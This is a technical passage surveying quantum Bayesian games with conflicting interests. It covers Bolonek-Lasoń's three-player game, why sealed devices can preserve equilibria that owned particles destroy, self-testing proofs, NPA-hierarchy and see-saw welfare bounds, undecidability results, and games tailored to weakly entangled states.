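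In all these examples, the players have identical payoffs of 0 or 1. For the magic square and three-player games, coordinating without error therefore means always winning, so these are pseudo-telepathy games. The definition is more informative when payoffs differ. In the three-player parity game, every winning combination of answers is an equilibrium even if the players know each other's types, because anyone who switches makes the whole group lose. No losing combination is an equilibrium, because any one player could switch and win. Entangled players, unlike classical ones, can therefore meet the zero-error requirement for all positive $v_0$ and $v_1$, despite their opposed interests.

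On the ring of five, players using the quantum strategy win every round, but the strategy is stable only because they don't know whether they are involved. If $v_1>v_0$, an uninvolved player who answered 0 would regret it on learning the others' types, since answering 1 would have given a higher payoff at no risk.

### A game that combines two Bell inequalities

Bolonek-Lasoń (2016), in *Three-player conflicting interest games and nonlocality*, instead extended the two-player approach of Pappa and colleagues. Bolonek-Lasoń wanted a game that treats the three players alike, limits their total payoff through a Bell inequality, and has classical equilibria that divide the total unequally. A single three-player inequality allowed only trivial games, so Bolonek-Lasoń combined two that were identical except that the two types were swapped.

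In the resulting game, all eight combinations of types are equally likely. The payoff table is complicated and contains some negative entries. Classical players can earn at most $9/4$ in total, and nine pure equilibria reach this limit. These equilibria form three groups, and those within a group differ only in which player takes which role.

| Strategies | First player's payoff | Each other player's payoff |
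|---|---|---|
| One copies their type, two always answer 0 | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| One answers the opposite of their type, two copy theirs | 1.375 | 0.4375 |
| One copies their type, two always answer 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first player is the one whose strategy differs from the other two. Only the last group is fair, and no fair classical equilibrium can give a player more than 0.75.

In the quantum version, the players share three qubits in a state equivalent to that of the triangle. They measure along directions in a single plane, and each turns the direction by 90° when their type is 1. All three then have the same expected payoff,

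$$\frac{26+12\sin s-8\cos s}{48},$$

where $s$ is the sum of the angles they use for type 0. Its largest value is $(26+4\sqrt{13})/48\approx0.842$. Everyone does better than in the fair classical equilibria, and better than in the first group too. Only the favoured player in the second group, who earns 1.375, would lose by changing to the quantum strategy.

Bolonek-Lasoń concludes that the quantum game has only fair equilibria and that entanglement therefore removes the conflict. The payoff table and the shared state were chosen together to make the players' payoffs equal for measurements in that plane. For other measurements, Bolonek-Lasoń argues that the players can't reproduce the unfair classical strategies, because those strategies require definite answers and any genuine measurement of one of these qubits gives a random result.

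The unfair classical equilibria return if players may ignore their qubits, as in Bolonek-Lasoń's two-player games. Bolonek-Lasoń doesn't test whether a player could gain by ignoring the qubit while the other two follow the quantum strategy, so the stability of the 0.842 payoff also depends on requiring players to use their qubits.

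## Holding the quantum state or only seeing its results

Bolonek-Lasoń's results depend on players measuring their qubits only in permitted ways, but nobody can enforce this rule when players hold the particles themselves. With the sealed devices that Abbott and colleagues consider, an organiser can enforce part of it, because a player may ignore the displayed result but cannot request any other measurement. Both arrangements allow the same tables $P(a|t)$, but the tables are not equally stable in the two.

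### Why owning the particles removes equilibria

The inclusion $Q(G)\subseteq Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ holds because a player who enters a false type and changes the result is in effect making a measurement that an owner of the particle could also make. The argument does not work in reverse, because a device offers few of the owner's measurements. The owner of a qubit can measure in any direction, but a device with two inputs and two answers offers only six measurements: either original measurement, either one with its answers reversed, and the two constant answers. Mixtures of these six add nothing useful.

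Owning the quantum state can remove equilibria. This is surprising because better equipment never hurts someone deciding alone, who can leave it unused. In a game, however, the other players have to expect that anyone with a profitable option will use it. *The wisdom in the qubit* (Scarpa, 2024) describes such options as ways out of an equilibrium, which a service provider closes by limiting the inputs. Wang and colleagues call the corresponding effect with classical advice "the price of knowing too much".

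Deckelbaum's example showed that a player holding part of a quantum state can gain by deviating even without private types. Zhang measures how large this gain can be when players hold the superposition $\sum_s\sqrt{p(s)}\,|s\rangle$ instead of receiving recommendations with probabilities $p(s)$ from a classical correlated equilibrium. With two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player gains at most about 0.2 by deviating. Zhang also constructs larger games in which deviating raises a player's payoff from almost 0 to almost 1.

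### The tilted solution

To show that $Q(G)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ can differ, Abbott and colleagues use the three-player parity game with $v_0=v_1=1$. In their family of "tilted" solutions, the first qubit starts in the state $\cos(\theta/2)|0\rangle+\sin(\theta/2)|1\rangle$ before edge operations entangle the three qubits. At $\theta=\pi/2$ this produces the triangle state, so the solution differs from the always-winning strategy only in its measurements. The first player measures $(X+Z)/\sqrt2$ for type 0 and $(X-Z)/\sqrt2$ for type 1. The other two measure $Z$ and $X$ as before.

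For the types 100, the relevant product of observables is

$$\frac{X-Z}{\sqrt2}\otimes Z\otimes Z.$$

On the triangle state, $X\otimes Z\otimes Z$ always gives $+1$, while $Z\otimes Z\otimes Z$ averages zero. The product therefore averages $1/\sqrt2$, and the sum of the answers is even with probability $\tfrac12(1+1/\sqrt2)\approx0.8536$. The same calculation for all eight combinations of inputs shows that the sum is even with probability 0.8536 when at most one input is 1, and odd with that probability otherwise. Any two of the answers, taken without the third, are independent and uniformly random.

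The players thus win 85.36% of the time on each of the four questions, for a welfare of 0.8536. The table, which applies to all three players, shows how often a player wins by using the device differently.

| True type | Input | Give the displayed answer | Reverse it | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.5 |
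| 1 | 0 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.5 |

A player with type 0 knows that exactly one of the others has type 1, so a false input changes which parity is more likely. Reversing the answer only undoes that change. A player with type 1 knows that the others have equal types, so a false input makes no difference. Several plans do as well as honesty, but none does better, so the table is in $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$.

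If the first player holds her qubit, she can measure $Z$ for type 0 and $X$ for type 1. The group then always wins again, and she gains $1-0.8536=0.1464$. The device offers only the directions halfway between these two, or their reverses. Either of the other players could also guarantee a win by changing measurements alone, using $(Z-X)/\sqrt2$ for type 0 and $(Z+X)/\sqrt2$ for type 1. But if two players make these changes at once, the group's winning probability returns to 0.8536, and if all three do, the group wins only half the time.

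### Why one failing solution is not enough

The tilted solution is not a quantum equilibrium, but its table would still be in $Q(G)$ if some other state and measurements produced the same table and were stable.

A noisy source comes close to doing this. Suppose it emits the triangle state with probability $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ and three completely random qubits otherwise, while all players measure $Z$ for type 0 and $X$ for type 1. They win with probability $0.707+0.293/2\approx0.8536$, and on each of the game's four questions every combination of answers is exactly as likely as in the tilted solution. But nobody can gain by deviating, because $Z$ and $X$ are the best measurements on the triangle state and no measurement helps when the qubits are random.

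The two solutions differ only for combinations of types that the game never draws. With types 000, for example, the tilted solution gives an even sum 85% of the time and the noisy one 50%. A complete table includes these rows because they determine what happens when a player enters a false type.

### How a table can identify its source

Excluding every alternative at once requires *self-testing*, which Šupić and Bowles (2019), in *Self-testing of quantum systems*, describe as inferring the state and measurements inside sealed boxes from the statistics alone. Rotating the state and measurements together doesn't change any probability, and neither does adding systems that the measurements ignore. Self-testing therefore identifies a solution only up to a *local isometry* $\Phi$, in which each player adds fresh particles and applies a reversible operation to their own systems.

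A table self-tests the state $|\psi\rangle$ and measurements $M$ if, for any other state $|\tilde\psi\rangle$ and measurements $\tilde M$ that produce it, some local isometry gives

$$\Phi|\tilde\psi\rangle=|\psi\rangle\otimes|\xi\rangle,\qquad \Phi\,\tilde M^{t_i}_{a_i}|\tilde\psi\rangle=\big(M^{t_i}_{a_i}|\psi\rangle\big)\otimes|\xi\rangle.$$

The leftover part $|\xi\rangle$ is called the junk state. If the players' state is a random mixture, the definition treats it as part of a larger pure state whose remainder nobody holds. This matters for equilibria because a player who held the remainder would have extra ways to deviate.

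Only a correlation that is not a mixture of others can self-test both a state and measurements. The tilted table meets this condition, but the noisy source's table does not. The proof by Abbott and colleagues, given here for $\theta=\pi/2$, is as follows.

1. *Find a Bell inequality that the table violates as strongly as possible.* Let $A_0,A_1$, $B_0,B_1$ and $C_0,C_1$ be the players' unknown observables, and consider

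$$\mathcal B=4(A_0+A_1)B_0C_0+2(A_0-A_1)B_1C_0+2(A_0-A_1)B_0C_1.$$

Fixed answers give at most 8 (Abbott and colleagues print half this value, which does not affect the proof). The tilted table gives $8\sqrt2\approx11.3$.

2. *Show that this is the quantum maximum.* Define $\tilde X_1=(A_0+A_1)/\sqrt2$ and $\tilde Z_1=(A_0-A_1)/\sqrt2$ for the first player. For the others, let $\tilde Z_2=B_0$, $\tilde X_2=B_1$, $\tilde Z_3=C_0$ and $\tilde X_3=C_1$. With $\tilde S_1=\tilde X_1\tilde Z_2\tilde Z_3$, $\tilde S_2=\tilde Z_1\tilde X_2\tilde Z_3$ and $\tilde S_3=\tilde Z_1\tilde Z_2\tilde X_3$, multiplying out gives

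$$8\sqrt2\,\mathbb 1-\mathcal B=2\sqrt2(\mathbb 1-\tilde S_1)^2+\sqrt2(\mathbb 1-\tilde S_2)^2+\sqrt2(\mathbb 1-\tilde S_3)^2.$$

The right side cannot have a negative average, so $\mathcal B$ averages at most $8\sqrt2$.

3. *Recover the stabilisers.* At the maximum, all three squares must average zero, so each $\tilde S_i$ leaves $|\tilde\psi\rangle$ unchanged. The unknown state therefore obeys the same three conditions that define the triangle state.

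4. *Recover the Pauli matrices.* These conditions imply that each player's $\tilde X_i$ and $\tilde Z_i$ square to the identity and satisfy $\tilde X_i\tilde Z_i=-\tilde Z_i\tilde X_i$ when they act on $|\tilde\psi\rangle$, just as $X$ and $Z$ do.

5. *Extract the qubits.* Each player can now use $\tilde X_i$ and $\tilde Z_i$ to swap the relevant part of their system into a fresh qubit. The three fresh qubits end up in the triangle state.

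Ordinary self-testing covers the measurements that the players are supposed to make, whereas an equilibrium must also withstand measurements that nobody makes. Abbott and colleagues therefore prove an additional relation,

$$\Phi\,\tilde X_i\tilde Z_i|\tilde\psi\rangle=\big(X_iZ_i|\psi\rangle\big)\otimes|\xi\rangle.$$

Any measurement matrix on a qubit is a combination of $\mathbb 1$, $X$, $Z$ and $iXZ$. Any deviation from the tilted solution therefore has a counterpart in every other solution with the same table, and both give the same payoff.

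The proof can also be finished more briefly, because a player who holds the particles can carry out the isometry physically, move the triangle state's qubit into a fresh one and make the deviating measurement there. This uses only the ordinary definition. It also settles whether a player can actually make the translated measurement, which the published argument does not address.

Either way, if the first player can gain in the tilted solution, she can gain in every solution that produces its table, so the table is not in $Q(G)$ and the two sets differ. Abbott and colleagues prove this equivalence for any three-player game with two types and two answers, and for all tilted solutions with $\theta$ between $\pi/4$ and $3\pi/4$. They say the same method works for other correlations with a strong enough self-test.

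The Bell inequality in the proof uses the combinations 000, 110 and 101, which the parity game never draws, so the result concerns complete tables. On the questions the game does draw, the noisy source could support the tilted players' answers in a quantum equilibrium. An organiser could remove this limitation by occasionally drawing the four missing combinations with no payoff, which would not change anyone's incentives. The example would still show no benefit from sealed devices, because owners can also reach the best equilibrium, which has a welfare of 1.

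### A game in which ownership lowers welfare

Scarpa writes that in some games, players can reach a socially optimal equilibrium through a service but not with their own particles. For the parity game and related five-player games, Abbott and colleagues have numerical evidence of small gaps in welfare but no proof.

Brunner and Linden's split version of the CHSH game, in which Alice's type decides which player receives the payoff, does allow a proof. If Bob holds his share of the quantum state, he can gain by departing from the usual CHSH strategy and measuring $X$. With a sealed device, he can choose only between $(Z+X)/\sqrt2$ and $(Z-X)/\sqrt2$, which predict Alice's $X$ result equally well once he reverses the answer where needed. He therefore gains nothing from a false input. Neither does Alice, so the CHSH table is in $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$.

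Players who hold their particles cannot expect a total above 2 in any equilibrium, whatever state they share. Bob is paid only when Alice has type 1. He then needs to match her answer if his type is 0 and give the opposite answer if his type is 1, so his difference operator for type 1 is minus the one for type 0. On eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, his best answers for the two types are therefore opposite. When Alice has type 0, she needs to match Bob's answer whichever type he has, so her gains and losses cancel, and Bob earns at most 2. On eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, Bob earns nothing on average and Alice earns at most 2. The total is a weighted average over the two cases, so it cannot exceed 2.

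Since 2 is also the best classical total, players who own the quantum state have no advantage over classical players in this game. Their average welfare is at most 1, compared with 1.41 for players with sealed devices.

### Distributing particles or offering a service

Since $Q(G)\subseteq Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$, an organiser who cares only about the best equilibrium never does worse with a service that works as promised. How far the players must trust that promise depends on the equilibrium. The always-winning strategy in the parity game is in $Q(G)$, so a player who opens the device cannot gain by measuring differently. The tilted equilibrium and the CHSH equilibrium in the split game remain equilibria only while the devices stay sealed and offer no extra settings. A third button for measuring $Z$ would be enough to destroy the tilted equilibrium.

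Letting players see only the results also preserves equilibria that an organiser might want to eliminate. With devices built for the tilted measurements, the players can remain at a winning probability of 0.8536 even though their particles would allow them to win with certainty. If they held the particles, any one of them would have a reason to make the correction.

A service also changes whom the players have to trust, because each player reveals their type to a provider. The provider could help its client cheat by selling them an extra measurement. Scarpa proposes auditing providers, as is done with certification authorities in cybersecurity.

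Abbott and colleagues mention blind quantum computation, in which a client has a server run a computation without revealing the input, the output or the computation itself to the server. This would protect the players' types, but a server that cannot identify which measurement a client has requested cannot restrict the client to the agreed measurements. An organiser who relies on this restriction would need a form of privacy that hides which permitted input a client chose but still excludes all other inputs.

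### When only some players own a device

Abbott and colleagues leave open the case in which some players own quantum devices and others have only classical access. They suggest this case may matter in cryptography, where an adversary can have better equipment than the honest parties and owning a device might be an advantage.

The containment proof treats one player at a time, so giving particles to one more player can remove equilibria but never add any. In the parity game, giving particles to one player is enough to remove the tilted equilibrium, because each of the three players could gain by choosing a new measurement.

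In the split CHSH game, the equilibrium remains stable if Alice holds her particle, but not if Bob holds his. Alice cannot gain by changing her measurement, because $Z$ is already her best choice for type 0 and she earns nothing with type 1 whatever she does. If Bob holds his particle, he can measure $X$, which raises his payoff from 1.41 to 2 and lowers hers from 1.41 to 0. The new outcome is stable because his answers for his two types are now always opposite and Alice cannot match both.

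## Finding the best welfare that quantum resources allow

Checking whether a given quantum strategy is stable is a routine calculation. Finding the stable strategy with the highest welfare is much harder, because the search covers every measurement on every shared state, however large. Researchers therefore bound the highest welfare from below with explicit strategies and from above by solving a relaxed version of the problem. If the two bounds are equal, that value is the maximum.

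### Welfare and Bell violations

Maximising social welfare over all quantum tables, without regard to stability, is the same as finding the largest quantum violation of a Bell inequality. In a common-interest game, the strategy that maximises welfare is automatically stable, so it is also the best equilibrium. In some of these games, players can only approach the maximum by using ever larger quantum systems. But each fixed size has a best strategy, which is an equilibrium, so the welfare of these equilibria approaches the same maximum.

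When players' interests conflict, the table with the highest welfare may not be an equilibrium, in which case the search has to exclude it. The second of the five-player ring games is an example. With $v_0+v_1=2$, as in the rest of this section, the always-winning strategy has a welfare of 1 whatever the individual values of $v_0$ and $v_1$. But it is not an equilibrium when $v_0<1/2$, because $v_0/v_1$ is then below the threshold of 1/3.

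In the three-player parity game, the conflict changes the Bell expression itself. Let $v_0=1-\delta$ and $v_1=1+\delta$, and write $A_i^{t}$ for player $i$'s answer with type $t$, counted as $+1$ for the answer 0 and $-1$ for the answer 1. A winner then earns $1-\delta A_i^t$, and averaging over questions and players gives

$$SW=\frac12+\frac M8-\frac{\delta}{24}\big(2L+S_{12}+S_{13}+S_{23}\big).$$

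Here $M$ is the sum of the average products $\langle A_1A_2A_3\rangle$ on 100, 010 and 001, minus the one on 111. $L$ is the sum of the six averages $\langle A_i^t\rangle$, and $S_{jk}$ is the CHSH expression for players $j$ and $k$. If $\delta=0$, only $M$ matters, and the always-winning strategy gives it the largest possible value, 4. If $v_1>v_0$, the players also benefit from answering 1 more often and from low CHSH values. The always-winning strategy provides neither benefit, because its answers are pairwise independent fair coin flips, so $L$ and all three $S_{jk}$ are zero.

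### An upper bound from moments

*Bounding the set of quantum correlations* (Navascués, Pironio and Acín, 2006) introduced the standard method for upper bounds, now called the NPA hierarchy. It replaces the unknown state and measurements with a table of averages, subject to conditions that any quantum strategy must satisfy.

For the CHSH game, we start with the list $\mathbb 1,A_0,A_1,B_0,B_1$, where the letters stand for the players' unknown observables. The entry of the matrix $\Gamma$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of the product of items $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entries are 1 because each observable squares to the identity. Entries such as $\langle A_0B_1\rangle$ come from the players' table $P(a|t)$. Others, such as $\langle A_0A_1\rangle$, involve two measurements that nobody can make together, so they are free variables in the program. But $\Gamma$ must have no negative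 eigenvalues, because $\langle f^*f\rangle$ cannot be negative for any linear combination $f$ of the listed items.

This condition is enough to recover Tsirelson's bound. Take $f_1=A_0-(B_0+B_1)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2=A_1-(B_0-B_1)/\sqrt2$. In the sum of their squares, the unobservable averages cancel:

$$\langle f_1^2\rangle+\langle f_2^2\rangle=4-\sqrt2\,S\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S\le2\sqrt2.$$

Longer lists give stronger conditions. Level $L$ of the hierarchy uses all products of up to $L$ observables. There are also intermediate levels, such as "1+AB", which is level 1 plus the products of one of Alice's observables and one of Bob's. Each level is a semidefinite program, and going up a level never raises the bound.

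Abbott and colleagues bound the welfare of equilibria by adding the equilibrium inequalities for players who query a device. These are linear in $P(a|t)$, so the problem remains a semidefinite program. Every table in $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ meets all the conditions, so the program's maximum cannot be lower than the true maximum over that set. It may be higher, because some tables that meet the conditions at a given level are not quantum.

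*No Finite NPA Level Characterizes the Complete Quantum Set* (Chaturvedi, 2026) proves that such tables exist at every finite level, even for two players with two types and two answers. The proof uses the expression $S+\alpha(\langle A_0\rangle+\langle B_0\rangle)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, its quantum maximum exceeds the classical limit by only about $\tfrac43(1-\alpha)^3$, and at any fixed level the error eventually becomes many times larger than this excess. Single-player averages like $\langle A_0\rangle$ and $\langle B_0\rangle$ also appear in the welfare of games with unequal payoffs, in the term $L$. The errors can still be tiny, since at $\alpha=0.9$ the whole quantum advantage is only about 0.001.

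The maximum of the same program is also a valid upper bound for players who own their particles, because $Q(G)\subseteq Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$. But the program does not capture the conditions for $Q(G)$, because it ignores these players' additional deviations, whose payoffs the table does not determine. Abbott and colleagues call the lack of good upper bounds for $Q(G)$ one of the main barriers to proving that the two forms of access lead to different welfare in these games.

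Longer products might get around this. The best-reply test requires $K-G_a$ to have no negative eigenvalues, where $G_a$ is a player's payoff operator for the action $a$ and $K=\sum_aM_aG_a$. This implies $\mathrm{Tr}\big(f^*(K-G_a)f\big)\ge0$ for every combination $f$ of products of that player's own observables. Each such condition is linear in the entries of a large enough $\Gamma$, so a program could impose it. These conditions would exclude only deviations that the player can build from the prescribed measurements, but the tilted solution fails because of such a deviation. Abbott and colleagues do not report such a bound.

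### Searching from below

Lower bounds come from explicit strategies. The usual way to find them is *see-saw optimisation*, which Abbott and colleagues take from a 2001 paper by Reinhard Werner and Michael Wolf:

1. Choose a state and measurements at random.
2. Keep everything fixed except one player's measurements. Welfare is linear in these, so a semidefinite program finds the best ones.
3. Do the same for each of the other players in turn.
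4. Keep all the measurements fixed and replace the state by the best one for them, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the welfare operator.
5. Repeat until the welfare stops rising.

No step can lower the welfare, but the procedure can stop too early. In the CHSH game, if it starts with both players always answering 0, neither player can improve on 3/4 by changing strategy alone. Changing the state has no effect either, because the players' answers don't depend on it, so the search stays at the classical limit.

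The result may also be unstable, so further rounds push it towards an equilibrium. For $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$, Abbott and colleagues add the requirement that nobody gains by changing the displayed answer. The full test also requires that nobody gains by giving a false input. The program can include these inequalities because they are linear in the one part of the solution that varies at each step. For $Q(G)$, each player in turn maximises their own payoff instead of the welfare. This may lower the welfare, but if the process settles, no player can gain by changing measurements. Abbott and colleagues report that it usually settles quickly.

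Even with many random starts, the search may miss the best equilibrium. It used one qubit per player, which is enough to maximise a Bell expression when everyone has two types and two answers, but may not be enough once equilibrium constraints apply. The best equilibrium can be a mixture of strategies, some of which are not stable on their own, and a player's single qubit cannot also carry a shared signal that selects between different pairs of measurements. The best classical equilibrium of the first ring game is such a mixture.

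Machine learning is another way to find lower bounds on the best welfare. *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery* (2025) trained agents on the conflicting-interest game of Pappa and colleagues without telling them which state or measurements to use. They reached an average payoff of 0.640154, compared with the known optimum of about 0.640165. In a game without a known optimum, judging how close such a result is to the best possible would still require an upper bound.

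### Accepting some losses

Abbott and colleagues found numerically that players in games with unequal payoffs can beat the always-winning strategy by sometimes losing. In the parity game, one can prove this by hand for small $\delta$. Let the players keep measuring $Z$ for type 0 and $X$ for type 1, but change the state. The best symmetric state combines three vectors: the triangle state, the equal superposition of the three states that result from applying $Z$ to one of its qubits, and the equal superposition of the three that result from applying $Z$ to two of them. In terms of these vectors, with $d=\delta/6$, the welfare operator is

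$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\sqrt3\,d&-\sqrt3\,d\\-\sqrt3\,d&\tfrac12-d&-d\\-\sqrt3\,d&-d&\tfrac12+d\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is $1+\delta^2/3$, up to terms of order $\delta^3$. The always-winning strategy has a welfare of exactly 1, so a slightly different state gives higher welfare whenever the payoffs differ slightly. The new table is also in $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ for small $\delta$, because every real deviation from the always-winning strategy then reduces a player's payoff by about half or more, and a small change of state cannot offset that loss.

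Players who own their particles can gain a little by adjusting their measurements. The gain is about 0.001 for $v_0=2/3$ and $v_1=4/3$, which have the same ratio as the earlier values of 1 and 2. If all three players turn $Z$ and $X$ about 4° towards each other, no player can gain by adjusting further, so the result is a quantum equilibrium. The table compares these strategies. The variance is the average squared distance of a player's payoff from its mean.

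| | Always winning | New state, sealed devices | New state, players own particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 1.032 | 1.031 |
| Chance of earning 4/3 | 50% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Chance of earning 2/3 | 50% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Chance of earning nothing | 0 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Variance of a player's payoff | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

The classical limit at these payoffs is 8/9, or about 0.889. The new strategies raise the average by about 3% but no longer guarantee at least 2/3 in every round, so a cautious player could reasonably prefer the always-winning strategy. Both new figures are lower bounds, since other states and measurements may do better.

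### Welfare curves for three families of games

Abbott and colleagues applied both methods to the parity game and the two ring games while varying $v_0$. For the upper bounds, they used a level of the hierarchy that contains every product with at most one observable from each player. With two types and two answers, there are $3^n$ such products for $n$ players, or 27 for the parity game and 243 for the ring games. For the lower bounds, they ran the see-saw search from five random starting points and kept the best result. In most cases, starting the search with every player measuring $Z$ for type 0 and $X$ for type 1 gave an equivalent result.

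The curves show three regimes. When $v_0$ is large enough, every player wants to answer 0, and shared randomness is enough for the best classical equilibrium to reach the upper bound, so no quantum resource can raise the welfare.

Around $v_0=v_1=1$, quantum players do better than classical ones. The always-winning strategy is optimal when the payoffs are equal. On either side of this point, the see-saw search finds equilibria in $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ whose welfare is higher than the always-winning strategy's and matches the upper bound, so they are the best possible with sealed devices. These equilibria are not stable if the players own the particles, and the best equilibria the search found in $Q(G)$ have slightly lower welfare. The difference grows as the payoffs become more unequal.

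When $v_0$ is small, the search finds nothing better than classical equilibria, but the upper bound lies well above them. Either better quantum equilibria exist and the search missed them, or a higher level of the hierarchy would lower the bound. In the second ring game, the upper bound falls below 1 in this regime. Quantum players can still produce the always-winning table, which has a welfare of 1, so a bound that ignored stability would be at least 1. This bound can be lower because the table is no longer an equilibrium.

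The largest differences between the two forms of access were small:

| Game | Values of $v_0$ for which always winning is an equilibrium | Largest gap found | Value of $v_0$ at the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity game | all | 0.023 | 0.26 |
| First ring game | 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.0021 | 0.67 |
| Second ring game | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.008 | 0.61 |

In the parity game and the second ring game, the gap is largest where the always-winning strategy does worse than the classical players. At $v_0=0.26$, for example, the classical limit of the parity game is about 1.06.

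The equilibria that match the upper bound in the middle regime are optimal to within the precision of the software. The evidence for the gaps is weaker, because the figures for $Q(G)$ are only the best of five searches, and a better search might narrow or close the gaps. Abbott and colleagues prove that $Q(G)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ can differ, but not that their best welfare differs in any of these games. Proving that would require an upper bound on the welfare in $Q(G)$ that is lower than the welfare players can reach with sealed devices.

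### Finding any equilibrium at all

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when it need not have the best welfare. *Quantum game theory and the complexity of approximating quantum Nash equilibria* (Bostanci and Watrous, 2021) studies games in which players exchange quantum systems with a referee over one or more rounds. The referee may begin by handing out an entangled state, so the framework includes the problem of finding stable measurements for a given state. An equilibrium always exists in these games, but knowing this does not provide a way to find one.

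They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. In the model problem of this class, one is given the start of a path in a huge network of one-way paths, along with a rule for moving a step forwards or backwards, and must find another place where a path begins or ends. Such a place must exist, but no known method always finds one quickly. Approximating a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is also PPAD-complete, so in this respect quantum games are no harder than classical ones. The theorem assumes that the input lists the players' payoff operators in full, as matrices whose size grows exponentially with the number of players. It does not cover choosing the shared state or finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

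Newer algorithms also look for some equilibrium rather than the best one, in games where each player independently prepares a quantum state for a referee to measure. If two players have exactly opposed payoffs, semidefinite programming solves these games efficiently. For other payoffs, *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues, 2025) extends a classical algorithm that gives one action a large bonus and follows the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. The equilibrium follows straight segments in a classical game but a curved path in the quantum version, where the algorithm has to work out which branch to follow at special points. The extension addresses a question that Bostanci and Watrous left open, but Ickstadt and colleagues describe the general problem as still largely unsolved.

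In *Guiding Agents of Quantum Games to Equilibrium using Matrix Exponential Fixed-Point Iteration*, Habibi, Abanto-Leon and Maghsudi (2026) present an algorithm in which each player responds to the others with some randomness, which is gradually reduced. The algorithm saves time and memory by not building the full matrix of the joint state. In their tests, it approached the same strategies as an established learning algorithm but had a smaller error after fewer steps. They do not prove that it converges in every game, and it is not designed to achieve high welfare. Using such a method for the problem in this section would require adding the shared state and then comparing many equilibria.

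### No procedure works for every game

No algorithm can compute the best quantum welfare for all games, even approximately. In *MIP*=RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved that this holds even for two-player common-interest games whose best quantum winning probability is known to be either 1 or at most 1/2, since no algorithm can always determine which it is. They showed how to turn any computer program into such a game. If the program eventually stops, entangled players can win with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it, and if it runs forever, they can win at most half the time. An algorithm that could always tell these cases apart would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

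In these games, the best equilibrium welfare equals the best quantum winning probability. So no general algorithm can approximate the best welfare over $Q(G)$ or $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ with error below 1/4, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1.

The result also limits the two-sided method. A computer could get rising lower bounds by trying ever larger quantum strategies, and falling upper bounds by working through the levels of the NPA hierarchy. If the two bounds always converged to the same number, this procedure would decide the question that Ji and colleagues proved undecidable, so in some games a gap must remain however long the computer runs. The gap arises because the hierarchy converges to the maximum for a broader class of strategies, *commuting-operator strategies*, in which the players may act on one common system as long as different players' operators commute. In a finite system, this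 is equivalent to giving each player a separate part, but in infinite systems it can allow more.

That broader maximum is no easier to compute. Lin (2025), in *MIPco=coRE*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether it is 1 or less than 1/2. Fanizza, Kroell and colleagues (2025), in *The NPA hierarchy does not always attain the commuting operator value*, showed that in some games no finite level of the hierarchy reaches it, although the bounds come arbitrarily close. With three players, deciding whether the quantum value is exactly 1 is harder still. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide this in every case, according to *On the complexity of zero gap MIP* (2020).

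These results don't rule out solving the small games considered here. Lin estimates that the known example with a permanent gap needs sets of questions and answers with around $10^{20}$ elements. *Gap-preserving reductions and RE-completeness of independent set games* (2025) stresses that particular classes of games may still have computable values. One such class is two-player games with two possible answers each, in which winning depends only on whether the answers are equal.

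For any number of players with two types and two answers each, qubits and shared randomness generate every quantum table. One could therefore find the best welfare over $Q_{\mathrm{corr}}(G)$ by solving a finite polynomial optimization problem. Exact methods exist but are far too slow for most practical purposes. It is less clear whether the same reduction works for $Q(G)$, because a table alone does not determine whether players who own their particles would deviate.

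## How much entanglement the advantage needs

The always-winning strategy in the three-player parity game uses a maximally entangled state. Local rotations turn this state into $(|000\rangle+|111\rangle)/\sqrt2$, and a poorer source might instead emit

$$\cos\theta\,|000\rangle+\sin\theta\,|111\rangle,$$

with less entanglement the further $\theta$ falls below 45°. If the players keep their measurements, the products of observables that decide the game average $\pm\sin2\theta$ instead of $\pm1$. The players then win with probability $(1+\sin2\theta)/2$. With $v_0=v_1=1$ the strategy is still an equilibrium, but it beats the classical limit of 3/4 only if $\theta$ exceeds 15°. Separable states never beat the classical limit in this game, whatever the payoffs. They produce only local correlations, and the best classical equilibrium already reaches the highest welfare that local correlations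 allow.

These limits apply to one fixed game. A designer who knows the state in advance can choose a game that suits it.

### Games made for weakly entangled pairs

Banik, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Qubit Pure Entanglement as Optimal Social Welfare Resource in Bayesian Game*, did this for every pure entangled state of two qubits. Their game has two types and two answers per player. Let $m$ and $n$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob answer 0 when their type is 0, and let $S$ be the CHSH expression. The payoffs are

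$$\langle u_A\rangle=\tfrac1{16}\big[3+\tfrac\eta2(S+2\zeta m)+(m-n)\big],\qquad\langle u_B\rangle=\tfrac1{16}\big[9+\tfrac\eta2(S+2\zeta m)-(m-n)\big],$$

where $\eta>0$ sets the scale and $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 2. The total depends only on $S+2\zeta m$, a "tilted" CHSH expression that also rewards Alice's answer 0. For each $\zeta$, one state $\cos\theta|00\rangle+\sin\theta|11\rangle$ gives the highest possible total, and the required $\theta$ shrinks towards zero as $\zeta$ approaches 2.

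For $\eta=16$ and $\theta=22.5°$, $\zeta$ is about 1.15. The best classical equilibria give Alice 2.34 and Bob 2.72, and the entangled pair gives them 2.40 and 2.77. A single maximally entangled pair would give no advantage here, because any measurement that exploits its entanglement makes the answers fair coin flips, which loses too much of the reward for answering 0.

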